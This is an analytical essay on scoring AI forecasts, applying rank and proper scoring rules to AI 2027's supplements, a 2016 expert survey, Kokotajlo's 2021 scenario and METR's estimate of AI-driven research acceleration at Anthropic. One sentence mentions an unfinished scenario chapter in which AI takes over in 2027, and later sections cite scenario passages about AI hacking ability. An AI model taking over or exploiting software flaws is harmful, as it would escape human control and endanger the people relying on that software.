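The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs in the right order. When it is used to grade forecasts of whether each milestone will happen by a certain date, a wrong forecast can score better than the true probabilities, as Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018) show in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*. This can happen because the index depends on the order in which milestones happened, while the forecast is only about whether each will have happened by the deadline.

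Suppose A has a 60% chance of happening in 2026 and, if it doesn't happen then, can't happen before 2028. B can't happen before 2027 and has a 70% chance of happening that year, regardless of A. An honest forecaster gives B a higher chance than A of happening by the end of 2027 (70% against 60%). But A comes first 60% of the time, B comes first 28% of the time, and neither happens by then in the other 12%. Over many such pairs, the honest forecaster gets an index of 32%, and someone who swaps the two probabilities gets 68%.

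In Blanche and colleagues' example, every patient has the same true risk at the deadline. The true risks get an index of 50%, no better than chance, while a wrong model gets 61.9%. Blanche and colleagues recommend the time-dependent AUC, which compares only pairs in which one event has happened by the deadline and the other hasn't. In the example with A and B, this leaves the 28% of cases where only B happens and the 18% where only A does, and the honest forecaster is right in 61% of them.

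Even the corrected measure uses only the ranking of the probabilities, so a forecaster could halve all of them and get the same score. The Brier and log scores would change. Counting concordant pairs is still appropriate for a story like AI 2027, which predicts an order but gives no probabilities.

### The supplements to AI 2027

Two supplements to AI 2027 do contain probabilities. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that it arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long the later stages will take. Both add up the waiting times for successive stages. The table shows the takeoff forecast, which defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one vastly better than the best human researchers.

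| Milestone | Median wait after the previous one | Median date | 80% range | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 0.3 years | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 0.3 years | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 0.16 years | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

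The simulation never produces a negative wait between milestones, so their order never reverses. The predicted order therefore has probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the order penalty is zero whatever happens, and a scorer can grade only the timing.

The one exception is a tie, in which the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland give this a 15% chance, so their Brier penalty for that forecast is 0.72 if it happens and 0.02 if it doesn't.

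The story's date for superintelligence also differs from its authors' median. Adding the three median waits, about nine months in total, to March 2027 gives the story's date, December 2027. The simulation's median is April 2028 because very long delays are possible.

If the coder arrives in March 2027 and the researcher ten months later, the researcher will be five months later than in the story, but the date will fall inside the takeoff forecast's 80% range. A panel of forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median wait of 0.55 years, which would be about three and a half months too short, compared with six and a half for Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. If the coder arrives in a year other than 2027, the takeoff forecast's condition fails and the scorer can't strictly grade it. The forecast also assumes that computing power for training stops growing, so the test would be imperfect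 even if the coder arrived in March 2027.

A range that runs past 2100 would contain almost any date for superintelligence, so a scorer has to penalize wide ranges as well as misses. Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score that does both. For an 80% range, the penalty is the width of the range plus, if the event falls outside it, ten times the distance from the event to the nearer end.

The choice of score can change which of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts for the automated coder does better. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from January 2027 to April 2030, a width of 39 months, and Lifland's runs from June 2027 to October 2070, a width of 520 months. On the interval score, Kokotajlo does better if the coder arrives before April 2034. Their medians are November 2027 and January 2030 respectively, so Lifland's median is closer if the coder arrives in December 2028 or later.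 If it arrives in 2031, Kokotajlo wins on the interval score and Lifland wins on the distance from the median. Both scores are proper, but as Waghmare and Ziegel explain, proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the scorer has to choose one in advance. These forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would void them.

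The timelines supplement has a fixed order too. One of its two methods starts from the point where AI systems max out RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and lists the gaps that remain before a superhuman coder, including handling large codebases, working without ready-made tests, and becoming fast and cheap enough. Lifland and Jurkovic define each milestone as the previous one plus something harder, so a later milestone can't be reached before an earlier one. Even if AI systems learned to work without ready-made tests before they could handle large codebases, the milestones would still occur in the forecast order. A scorer who wants to test the order has to define each skill separately.

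The simulation also draws gap lengths that are positively correlated, because whatever makes one gap hard probably makes the others hard. If the first gap takes twice as long as expected, the forecast implies that the next ones will probably take longer than expected too. Scoring each gap separately against its original median would penalize the forecasters several times for one underlying error.

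The scorer also has to decide which version to grade. Lifland revised the timelines model in May 2025, and a note from that December reports a coding error that had made its median about nine months too early. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, then replaced both supplements with a single model that put full coding automation three to five years later than before. As with the time-horizon curves, a grade for AI 2027 should use the probabilities readers were shown in April 2025, even though they include the error.

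*Takeoff Forecast* contains one claim about order that its definitions don't settle. In its central case, an AI that matches the company's median researcher arrives up to three months before the superhuman coder. Such a system could make up for mediocre ideas with very good coding, or coding could be the last skill it needs. Kokotajlo and Lifland give no probability for this order, but they could still add one before either milestone arrives.

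## Testing the method on earlier AI forecasts

Most of AI 2027's milestones aren't due yet, so older forecasts are a better test of these methods. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when AI would be able to do dozens of tasks, and Kokotajlo wrote his first scenario in 2021. By late 2026 the outcomes of both are largely known.

### Nine tasks from the 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. They asked when 32 tasks would become feasible for AI, averaged the respondents' probabilities, and reported how many years it would take the average to reach 50%. They also asked about whole occupations, such as truck driving.

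The table covers eight of the tasks and truck driving, with waits measured from 1 June 2016. For truck driving it uses the middle of 2027, because the paper's headline forecast gives only the year. An impressive demonstration is enough under the lenient reading, while the strict reading requires AI to meet the survey's full definition.

| Task | Predicted | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
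| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Jan 2020 | Jul 2019 | Jul 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Jan 2022 | Oct 2024 | censored |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | Jun 2022 | Oct 2019 | censored |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | Aug 2024 | Aug 2021 | Aug 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Mar 2025 | Mar 2020 | Mar 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | Jan 2026 | Mar 2023 | Mar 2023 |
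| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than people | mid-2027 | May 2025 | censored |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam maths competition | Mar 2050 | Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 |
| Routinely prove publishable new theorems | Oct 2059 | Oct 2026 | censored |

Five of the dates are the same in both columns. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at six-player poker in July 2019. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set in March 2020. OpenAI released Codex, which could write a sorting algorithm on request, in August 2021. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on a US history exam that includes essays. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate exam on which the best student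 got 90. The problems had been public for almost a year by then.

The other four dates depend on how literally the scorer takes the definition. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in October 2019, ranking above 99.8% of active players, but the task was to beat the best players at least half the time. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, showed a robot folding clothes in October 2024, but it was much slower than a shop employee, and no robot has clearly matched an employee since. Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in May 2025, on one route with a handful of trucks.

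Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in research mathematics by October 2026. The survey's definition also requires the AI to come up with the theorems itself, but people had already posed these problems.

On the lenient reading, 31 of the 36 pairs happened in the predicted order, so tau is 0.72. A random order would do at least as well only 0.3% of the time. But nearly half of the correct pairs involve the two mathematics tasks, which almost everyone in 2016 would have put last. On the strict reading, the scorer can judge 30 pairs, and 20 of them happened in the predicted order. Tau falls to 0.33, and a random order would do at least as well about 17% of the time.

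The strict column still counts poker as achieved, which is lenient. Pluribus started every hand with the same number of chips, whereas in a tournament players' stacks grow and shrink until one player has all the chips. If poker is treated as censored too, tau is −0.08.

Small differences between the predicted dates shouldn't count for much either. The survey gave each task to a random subset of respondents, so nobody ranked the whole list. The StarCraft and laundry dates are five months apart and come from the answers of 24 and 30 people. Treating tasks with predicted dates less than a year apart as unranked raises the lenient tau to 0.82 and the strict tau to 0.36.

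### Did mathematics overtake laundry?

The researchers expected AI to fold laundry 28 years before it could match the best Putnam entrants. On the strict reading, the Putnam result came first. It came 9.4 years after the survey instead of the predicted 33.8, a pace (predicted time divided by actual time) of 3.6. Laundry was predicted to take 5.6 years and has already taken more than ten, so its pace is below 0.55. For the Putnam result to come first, its pace had to be six times that of laundry, and it was more than six and a half times.

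On the lenient reading, the milestones came in the predicted order, but by small margins. The laundry robot came 13 months before the Putnam score, and the driverless trucks came six months before it instead of the predicted 23 years. A scorer who looked only at tau would call both pairs correct and miss how badly the researchers misjudged the relative difficulty of physical and mathematical work. Testing whether robotics lagged in general would also require dating the survey's other physical tasks, which include assembling any LEGO set and beating the fastest runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot.

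Some censored tasks may also be feasible already, even though nobody has done them. The survey was about feasibility, which the 2023 edition defined as whether "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". One task in the 2016 list was to beat the best Go players after training on no more games than a human professional has played. It's missing from the table because companies have had little reason to try it, so the lack of a result is weak evidence that the task is infeasible. The same doubt applies to StarCraft, which DeepMind stopped working on after AlphaStar. It applies less to laundry, since many robotics companies would like to sell a machine that does it well.

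### The dates were mostly too late

The median delay depends much less on definitions than tau does. The median task came 34 months early on the lenient reading. The strict reading gives the same figure unless research mathematics takes until the end of 2056 or longer.

But part of this comes from the choice of scoring day. In October 2026, a task predicted for 2050 can be scored as early but not yet as late. Three of the nine tasks were due after the scoring day, so they could only move the median toward early. Among the six already due, the median is 33 months early on the lenient reading and 20 months early on the strict one. With poker censored as well, three of the six would be early and three late, and the median would be at least nine months late. The researchers' dates were too late for software and too soon for laundry, which a single median doesn't show.

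### What the later surveys changed

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey that re-questioned respondents from 2016. They expected AI to write a *New York Times* best-seller by 2034. The paper gives their earlier forecast as 2059, but Grace and colleagues had published 2049, so the forecast moved 15 years earlier rather than 25. Scorers should therefore take predicted dates from the original source. By 2023 the forecast was about 2030, according to AI Impacts, the research group that runs the main series of surveys.

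That 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared its forecast dates for 32 tasks with those from the previous year's survey. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year.

The order of the tasks also changed between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to work out the physical laws of a virtual world by 2031, about 19 years before it matched the best Putnam entrants. In 2023 they expected the virtual-world task to take until 2035, but the Putnam to take no more than ten years. The two tasks swapped places mostly because the Putnam date moved at least 16 years earlier. The date for research mathematics also moved earlier, from 2059 to about 2045, but it was still the last of the tasks that appeared in both surveys.

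Respondents still expected physical work to come before hard mathematics. In 2023, they put wiring a new house 17 years away and solving a long-standing mathematical problem 27 years away. Examples of such problems include the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026. Nobody has formally validated the proof yet, and doing so could take several years. If the proof holds up, mathematics again came before physical work, since robots aren't wiring houses.

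Researchers had not expected this even shortly before it happened. In the next survey, in December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected it sooner, giving a 60% chance by 2040, but that question also counted AI that substantially helped people find a solution.

The surveys also show that dates from different questions may not be comparable. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two events should be nearly the same. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the 69-year gap, but they suspect the framing. The format of the question also affected the answers. Respondents who named a year for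 each probability expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for each year expected it in 34. A scorer should compare only tasks that respondents dated in the same format, as the nine in the table nearly were.

### The 2021 scenario

In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*. It covers 2022 to 2026, and he wrote it in chronological order, as he and his colleagues later did with AI 2027. An unfinished chapter on 2027 describes AI taking over that year.

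The scenario has an excellent reputation. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that "He got it all right", then listed three exceptions: the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) assessed 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong. Its author spent about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition. He thought the technical predictions were generally more accurate than those about society, and that the scenario underestimated AI's capabilities.

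Those grades leave out the order. The seven milestones below include the exceptions that Alexander listed and some of the best-known successes.

| Milestone | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so | 2023 | late 2023 |
| The US restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | October 2022 |
| AI propaganda is widespread and influential | 2024 | censored |
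| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | censored |
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | November 2022 |
| Models work for longer before they answer | 2025 | September 2024 |
| AI assistants do serious economic work | 2026 | 2026 |

Excluding pairs predicted for the same year leaves 17 pairs. Nine happened in the predicted order and eight in the reverse order, so tau is 0.06, barely better than chance. This score is too harsh for the scenario as a whole, because the list contains its most famous errors and few of its many correct details. The score is useful for finding which errors damaged the order.

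The events that happened early caused only two of the eight reversals. Export controls came about 21 months before the middle of their forecast year, 2024, and Diplomacy came about 31 months before the middle of its forecast year, 2025. Each was out of order only with the revenue milestone forecast for 2023, and the two happened in the predicted order relative to each other. The other six reversals involve the two milestones that did not happen, because every milestone forecast for 2025 or 2026 did. Without those two milestones, seven of nine pairs are in the right order and tau is 0.56.

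The propaganda may have appeared after all. Kokotajlo says in an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) that he "basically missed this", but that the effect could be as big as he predicted without anyone realising, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. If propaganda did arrive in 2024, tau rises to 0.25. The chip factories are a clearer miss, since seven opened between 2022 and 2024 and none could make the most advanced chips.

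### When the order was right for the wrong reason

The Diplomacy and AI assistant milestones happened in the predicted order. In the story, the first leads to the second because developers train language models on Diplomacy and other games, which produces an assistant that can pursue goals. This pair ought to be among the most valuable on the list because it tests that causal claim.

But the explanation was wrong. The assistants came from training on mathematics, programming and web research rather than on games, and Kokotajlo calls his account of how they would arise "totally wrong". Meta's Cicero did play Diplomacy well in 2022, though Kokotajlo told Collier that this depended on its opponents not knowing they were playing against an AI. A scorer who counted only causal pairs would still mark this pair as a success. To avoid that, the list also needs to include the scenario's intermediate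 steps, such as a company selling an assistant that it trained largely on games.

The scenario did better on the direction of the technology. Kokotajlo describes a move from models that predict text to models that generate it, then to models that reason in writing before they answer, and finally to agents. Each step builds on the one before, so the order was unlikely to be wrong. He deserves more credit for the dates than for the order, though he admits that some luck was involved. Models that reason at length arrived within months of the predicted year, and he considers 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant, as the scenario predicted.

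How much skill this took depends on what other informed people expected in 2021. Kokotajlo invited critics to compare his scenario with any they had written that year in similar detail. Such a scenario would provide the ideal naive order, but hardly anyone wrote one. In a comment on the post, Thane (2025) asks whether the predictions were unusually good, or whether Kokotajlo made fairly basic extrapolations about things nobody else was paying attention to. Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the post "about right" at the time. He also considers AI 2027 more speculative, because it attempts to forecast an intelligence explosion after two years of ordinary growth. A good record on the 2021 scenario is therefore better evidence about AI 2027's chapters for 2025 and 2026 than about the rest.

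### Who was too early and who was too late

Todd is a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and his review covers forecasts from the 18 months before October 2026. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were almost the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that reading "six months" in their forecasts as six to 18 months would have worked well.

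A delay of up to a year is small compared with researchers' 24-year error on the Putnam, but it can be large relative to a short forecast. If a milestone forecast to take six months takes 18, progress was only a third as fast as predicted. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has been 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted, which is at the better end of the range that Todd's rule implies.

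Most of Todd's evidence concerns scores at a fixed date, which avoids the bias towards early arrivals in the 2016 survey. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025. He expected 97% in 2030, and the score was already 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% at the end of 2025. His forecasts for both tests were higher than most people's. METR's 80% time horizon also grew faster than expected, reaching three hours in April 2026, when most forecasters had expected it to do so by the end of the year.

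He blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the older trend and the newer one. The faster trend continued. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, but many people would expect a score of 10% to reach only 12% in that time.

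His largest error was giving a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem before the end of 2027. If the Navier–Stokes proof stands, his Brier penalty is 0.86, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not have large effects on economic growth or employment by now. They predicted AI capabilities too late but were roughly right about the timing of wider economic effects. A scenario that corrected only their dates for capabilities could therefore still put technical and economic milestones in the wrong order.

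## Research speed-up, security and politics that came out of order

By November 2026, three developments seemed to have come earlier than AI 2027 predicted. AI was speeding up AI research, a model had become alarmingly good at finding security flaws, and the US government was fighting with an AI company over safety. An early event breaks the predicted order only if it happens before a milestone that the scenario puts ahead of it.

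### How much faster research has become

The main evidence for the research speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

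The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In a summary quoted on the blog thezvi, METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

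In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7, five months ahead of AI 2027. Progress on the index is 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9. Adding 80% of that increase, or 0.72, to the original 1 gives about 1.7.

Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. If the estimate is right, the Brier penalty for that forecast is at least 0.92 out of a possible 1. In the summer, the project had graded overall progress at about 75% of the scenario's predicted pace, so the research speed-up, which drives the 2027 chapters, seemed to be early while most other items were late.

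### Putting the speeds on one scale

AI 2027's multiplier and METR's estimate measure different things. The scenario's figures of 1.5 for early 2026 and 3 for January 2027 cover only algorithmic progress, while METR estimated the pace of progress as a whole. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, the two are related by

overall pace = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*

where *m* is the multiplier on algorithmic progress and *s* is the share of ordinary progress that comes from better algorithms. AI 2027 puts *s* at about half, so an overall pace of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4. The table does the same for other estimates and assumes throughout that AI is responsible for 80% of the increase.

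| METR's estimate of overall pace | Pace due to AI | Multiplier on algorithms | When the scenario reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3, low case | 1.24 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 1.4, with all developers' models included | 1.32 | 1.6 | Mid-2026 |
| 1.9, Anthropic's models only | 1.72 | 2.4 | Around January 2027 |
| 3, high case | 2.6 | 4.2 | Just after March 2027 |

The January date comes from the scenario's text, in which the latest Agent-1 could double the pace of algorithmic progress and Agent-2 triples it. On this conversion, the central estimate puts reality two or three months ahead of AI 2027, about half the lead that Lifland and colleagues report. The lead is sensitive to *s*. If better algorithms account for only a quarter of ordinary progress, an overall pace of 1.7 requires a multiplier of 3.8, close to the scenario's value for March 2027, and the lead grows to four or five months.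 In METR's low case there is no lead, and research in October 2026 ran at a speed that the scenario gives for the start of that year.

The baselines also differ. AI 2027 compares OpenBrain with the same company without AI, whereas METR compares Anthropic with its own past, when its researchers already had some help from AI. If that help had raised the overall pace by 5% on average, the 1.72 in the table would become 1.81 and the multiplier 2.6, which would make reality look slightly further ahead.

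A third figure, the speed-up in one person's work, doesn't belong in the comparison. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. In May, METR (2026) had objected similarly to an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. Still, the gap between 12 and 2 resembles the one in AI 2027, where AI coders much faster than humans only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress.

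The lead may also be very recent. In one version of their calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. That corresponds to a multiplier of 1.4, slightly below the scenario's value for early 2026. On that assumption, a scorer would have found research a little late in May but early by November.

### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

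There are also doubts about METR's independence. Mother Jones reports that one of the report's co-authors was offered a job by Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. Still, METR concluded that Anthropic's public account understated the acceleration of its research. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same document.

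A more serious problem is that the published numbers depend heavily on how METR analysed them. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis choices. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify.

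OpenAI's data point to a smaller effect. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI used a similar measure in November and found only a small increase in its rate of progress, even though many of its employees used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. AI 2027 follows the leading company, so the choice between Anthropic and OpenAI matters more than any detail of METR's statistics. A scorer who counts the first company to reach a milestone can use Anthropic, but one who has already graded OpenBrain's revenue and valuation by OpenAI's figures has less reason to switch companies for this item.

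None of this changes the order of the milestones the scenario connects. In the scenario, the 1.9x research uplift comes after the coding test and before the superhuman coder. AI passed the coding test between about May and July 2026, and there is still no superhuman coder. Sources at Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by contributing fully autonomously. If Anthropic has reached 1.9x, all three milestones are in the predicted order so far. If it hasn't, the coding test still came before the uplift as predicted, but the order of the uplift and the superhuman coder can't be judged yet.

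### Did research speed up before AI could do long tasks?

The list of milestones leaves out the time horizon, on which much of AI 2027's timetable depends. If research speed doubled while AI systems could complete only very short tasks, the effect would seem to have come before its cause. The most striking evidence that the tasks are still short comes from the writer Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which uses figures from OpenAI and Google on work their researchers actually gave to AI.

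| Source of the figure | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|
| Real tasks at Google | About 9 minutes |
| Real tasks at OpenAI, with Naam's adjustment | 16 minutes |
| METR's tests, for Claude Mythos Preview | 4 hours |
| Todd's estimate from Anthropic's index | 30–40 hours |
| AI 2027's April 2025 model, for the end of 2026 | 3 working weeks |
| AI 2027's original graph, for late 2026 | Months |

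Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the tools the AI was using. Even so, he finds that benchmark scores imply task lengths 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The original scenario overestimates the length of real tasks more than 100-fold.

Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR defines the length of a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. If the companies' researchers estimated task lengths from their own working speed, dividing the gaps by ten would leave about 3 and 4, or roughly two doublings, which is about eight months of progress at one doubling every four months. The choice of success rate can have an equally large effect. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in December 2025 was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but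 only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or the METR trend predicted. A difference in how task lengths are measured can't explain this, because the growth rate should be unaffected if every length is off by the same factor. However, researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may give better models harder or vaguer work, so the measured horizon could stay nearly flat while the help became more valuable. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, but those tasks are tidier than real research.

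Comparing Anthropic's acceleration with OpenAI's task lengths would mix data from two companies. At OpenAI, real tasks are short and the rate of progress has risen only a little, which is roughly what we would expect if the two are linked. At Anthropic, the rate has risen a lot, but Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company hasn't released similarly detailed figures. So no company has published evidence of both a doubled pace and very short real tasks.

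The benchmark figures allow a fairer comparison, since Todd's estimate comes from the same index as METR's main result. His 30–40 hours is about a third of the three working weeks that AI 2027's April 2025 model projected for the end of 2026. The gap is a little under two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate. Research speed is probably a few months ahead of the scenario and task length several months behind it. The research speed-up seems to have needed less autonomy than the model assumed.

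AI 2027 never made the ability to do long tasks a condition for the first acceleration. In its early-2026 chapter, the AI Futures Project describes Agent-1 as "bad at even simple long-horizon tasks" and compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Agent-1 still makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, because people can divide a day's work into smaller pieces. In METR's account of Anthropic in October 2026, researchers use AI mostly as an assistant, as they do in that chapter, although the speed matches the scenario's start of 2027. AI 2027 ties the superhuman coder to task horizons of years, and nobody has built one yet.

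In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August the AI Futures Project doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, and it preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. A horizon is a poor intermediate milestone because the forecasters have changed their minds about what level would matter.

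In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project forecast full coding automation later than it originally had, largely because it had come to expect less acceleration of research before coding was fully automated. METR's finding suggests that its original forecast of this acceleration was closer to the truth than the revised one. Other experts had also expected little acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi.

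The November update gives a unanimous forecast, made after the METR report, of a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Its methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The median was February 2027 among model runs that matched an acceleration of 1.7 in November. Requiring the runs to match 1.2 in May as well produced later dates, because it ruled out many paths on which research accelerated faster. Zvi Mowshowitz responded in *Quickly, There's No Time*, on his blog thezvi, that he put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

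These forecasts have returned to the scenario's date of August or September 2027, but that doesn't confirm the date, because they come from largely the same people and rest heavily on one report about one company. They also don't show whether the remaining steps will follow in the predicted order.

### One hacking model and several passages

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including every major operating system and web browser. The owner of the 53-prediction tracker considers this about a year early, because AI 2027 gives Agent-2 comparable abilities in early 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* instead compares it with a sentence about Agent-1 in the scenario's late-2025 chapter, which would make it late. The update also compares Anthropic's decision to restrict access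 to the model with the scenario's January 2027 chapter.

| Passage in AI 2027 | Date in the scenario | Delay if Mythos is the match |
|---|---|---|
| Training to code also makes Agent-1 a good hacker | Late 2025 | 4 to 7 months |
| OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house | January 2027 | −9 months |
| Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers | February 2027 | −10 months |

The tracker's match is better than FutureSearch's first match on level of ability. A system that finds severe flaws across nearly all widely used software has gone well beyond "good hacker", and the February 2027 passage describes many copies of Agent-2 searching for and exploiting weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. FutureSearch does have a good reason for its match, because Anthropic's security team wrote that the hacking ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy,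 which is also the scenario's explanation. But that explanation could apply to a weak hacker as well as a strong one, so it can't be used to identify the date.

Mythos also doesn't establish that the Agent-1 milestone arrived late. If the milestone is "a good hacker", its date is that of the first model to meet the threshold. Mythos shows that some model had met it by April 2026, but an earlier one may have done so with less attention. To call the milestone late, the scorer would have to check the previous models, for instance against the threshold of 85% on Cybench.

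The two passages should therefore be separate milestones. The good-hacker milestone has an actual date of April 2026 at the latest. The milestone for a hacker close to the best humans has a provisional date of April 2026, ten months early, but confirming it would require a direct comparison with human experts. The pair shouldn't count toward tau, because a model can't reach the higher level without reaching the lower one.

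The match with Agent-2's secrecy is looser. OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2's abilities secret, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos, described its abilities and gave about 40 organisations access for defensive work. A scorer would record the milestone as nine months early if it required only that a company withhold its best model from general sale, but as not yet met if it required the company to keep the model's abilities secret.

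### Did risks arrive before capabilities?

The tracker's owner generalizes from Mythos and a few similar cases. He writes that most of the capabilities the scenario predicted are behind schedule, while the developments it predicted in safety, security and governance are often early. Risks are therefore arriving before the capabilities that the scenario expected to produce them.

His own table gives this pattern little support. It lists 3 of its 53 predictions as ahead and 4 as behind. Even if all 3 early ones concerned risks and all 4 late ones concerned capabilities, they would form only 12 pairs of a risk and a capability. Without dates, we can't tell from the labels whether the events in any pair happened in the opposite order from the forecast.

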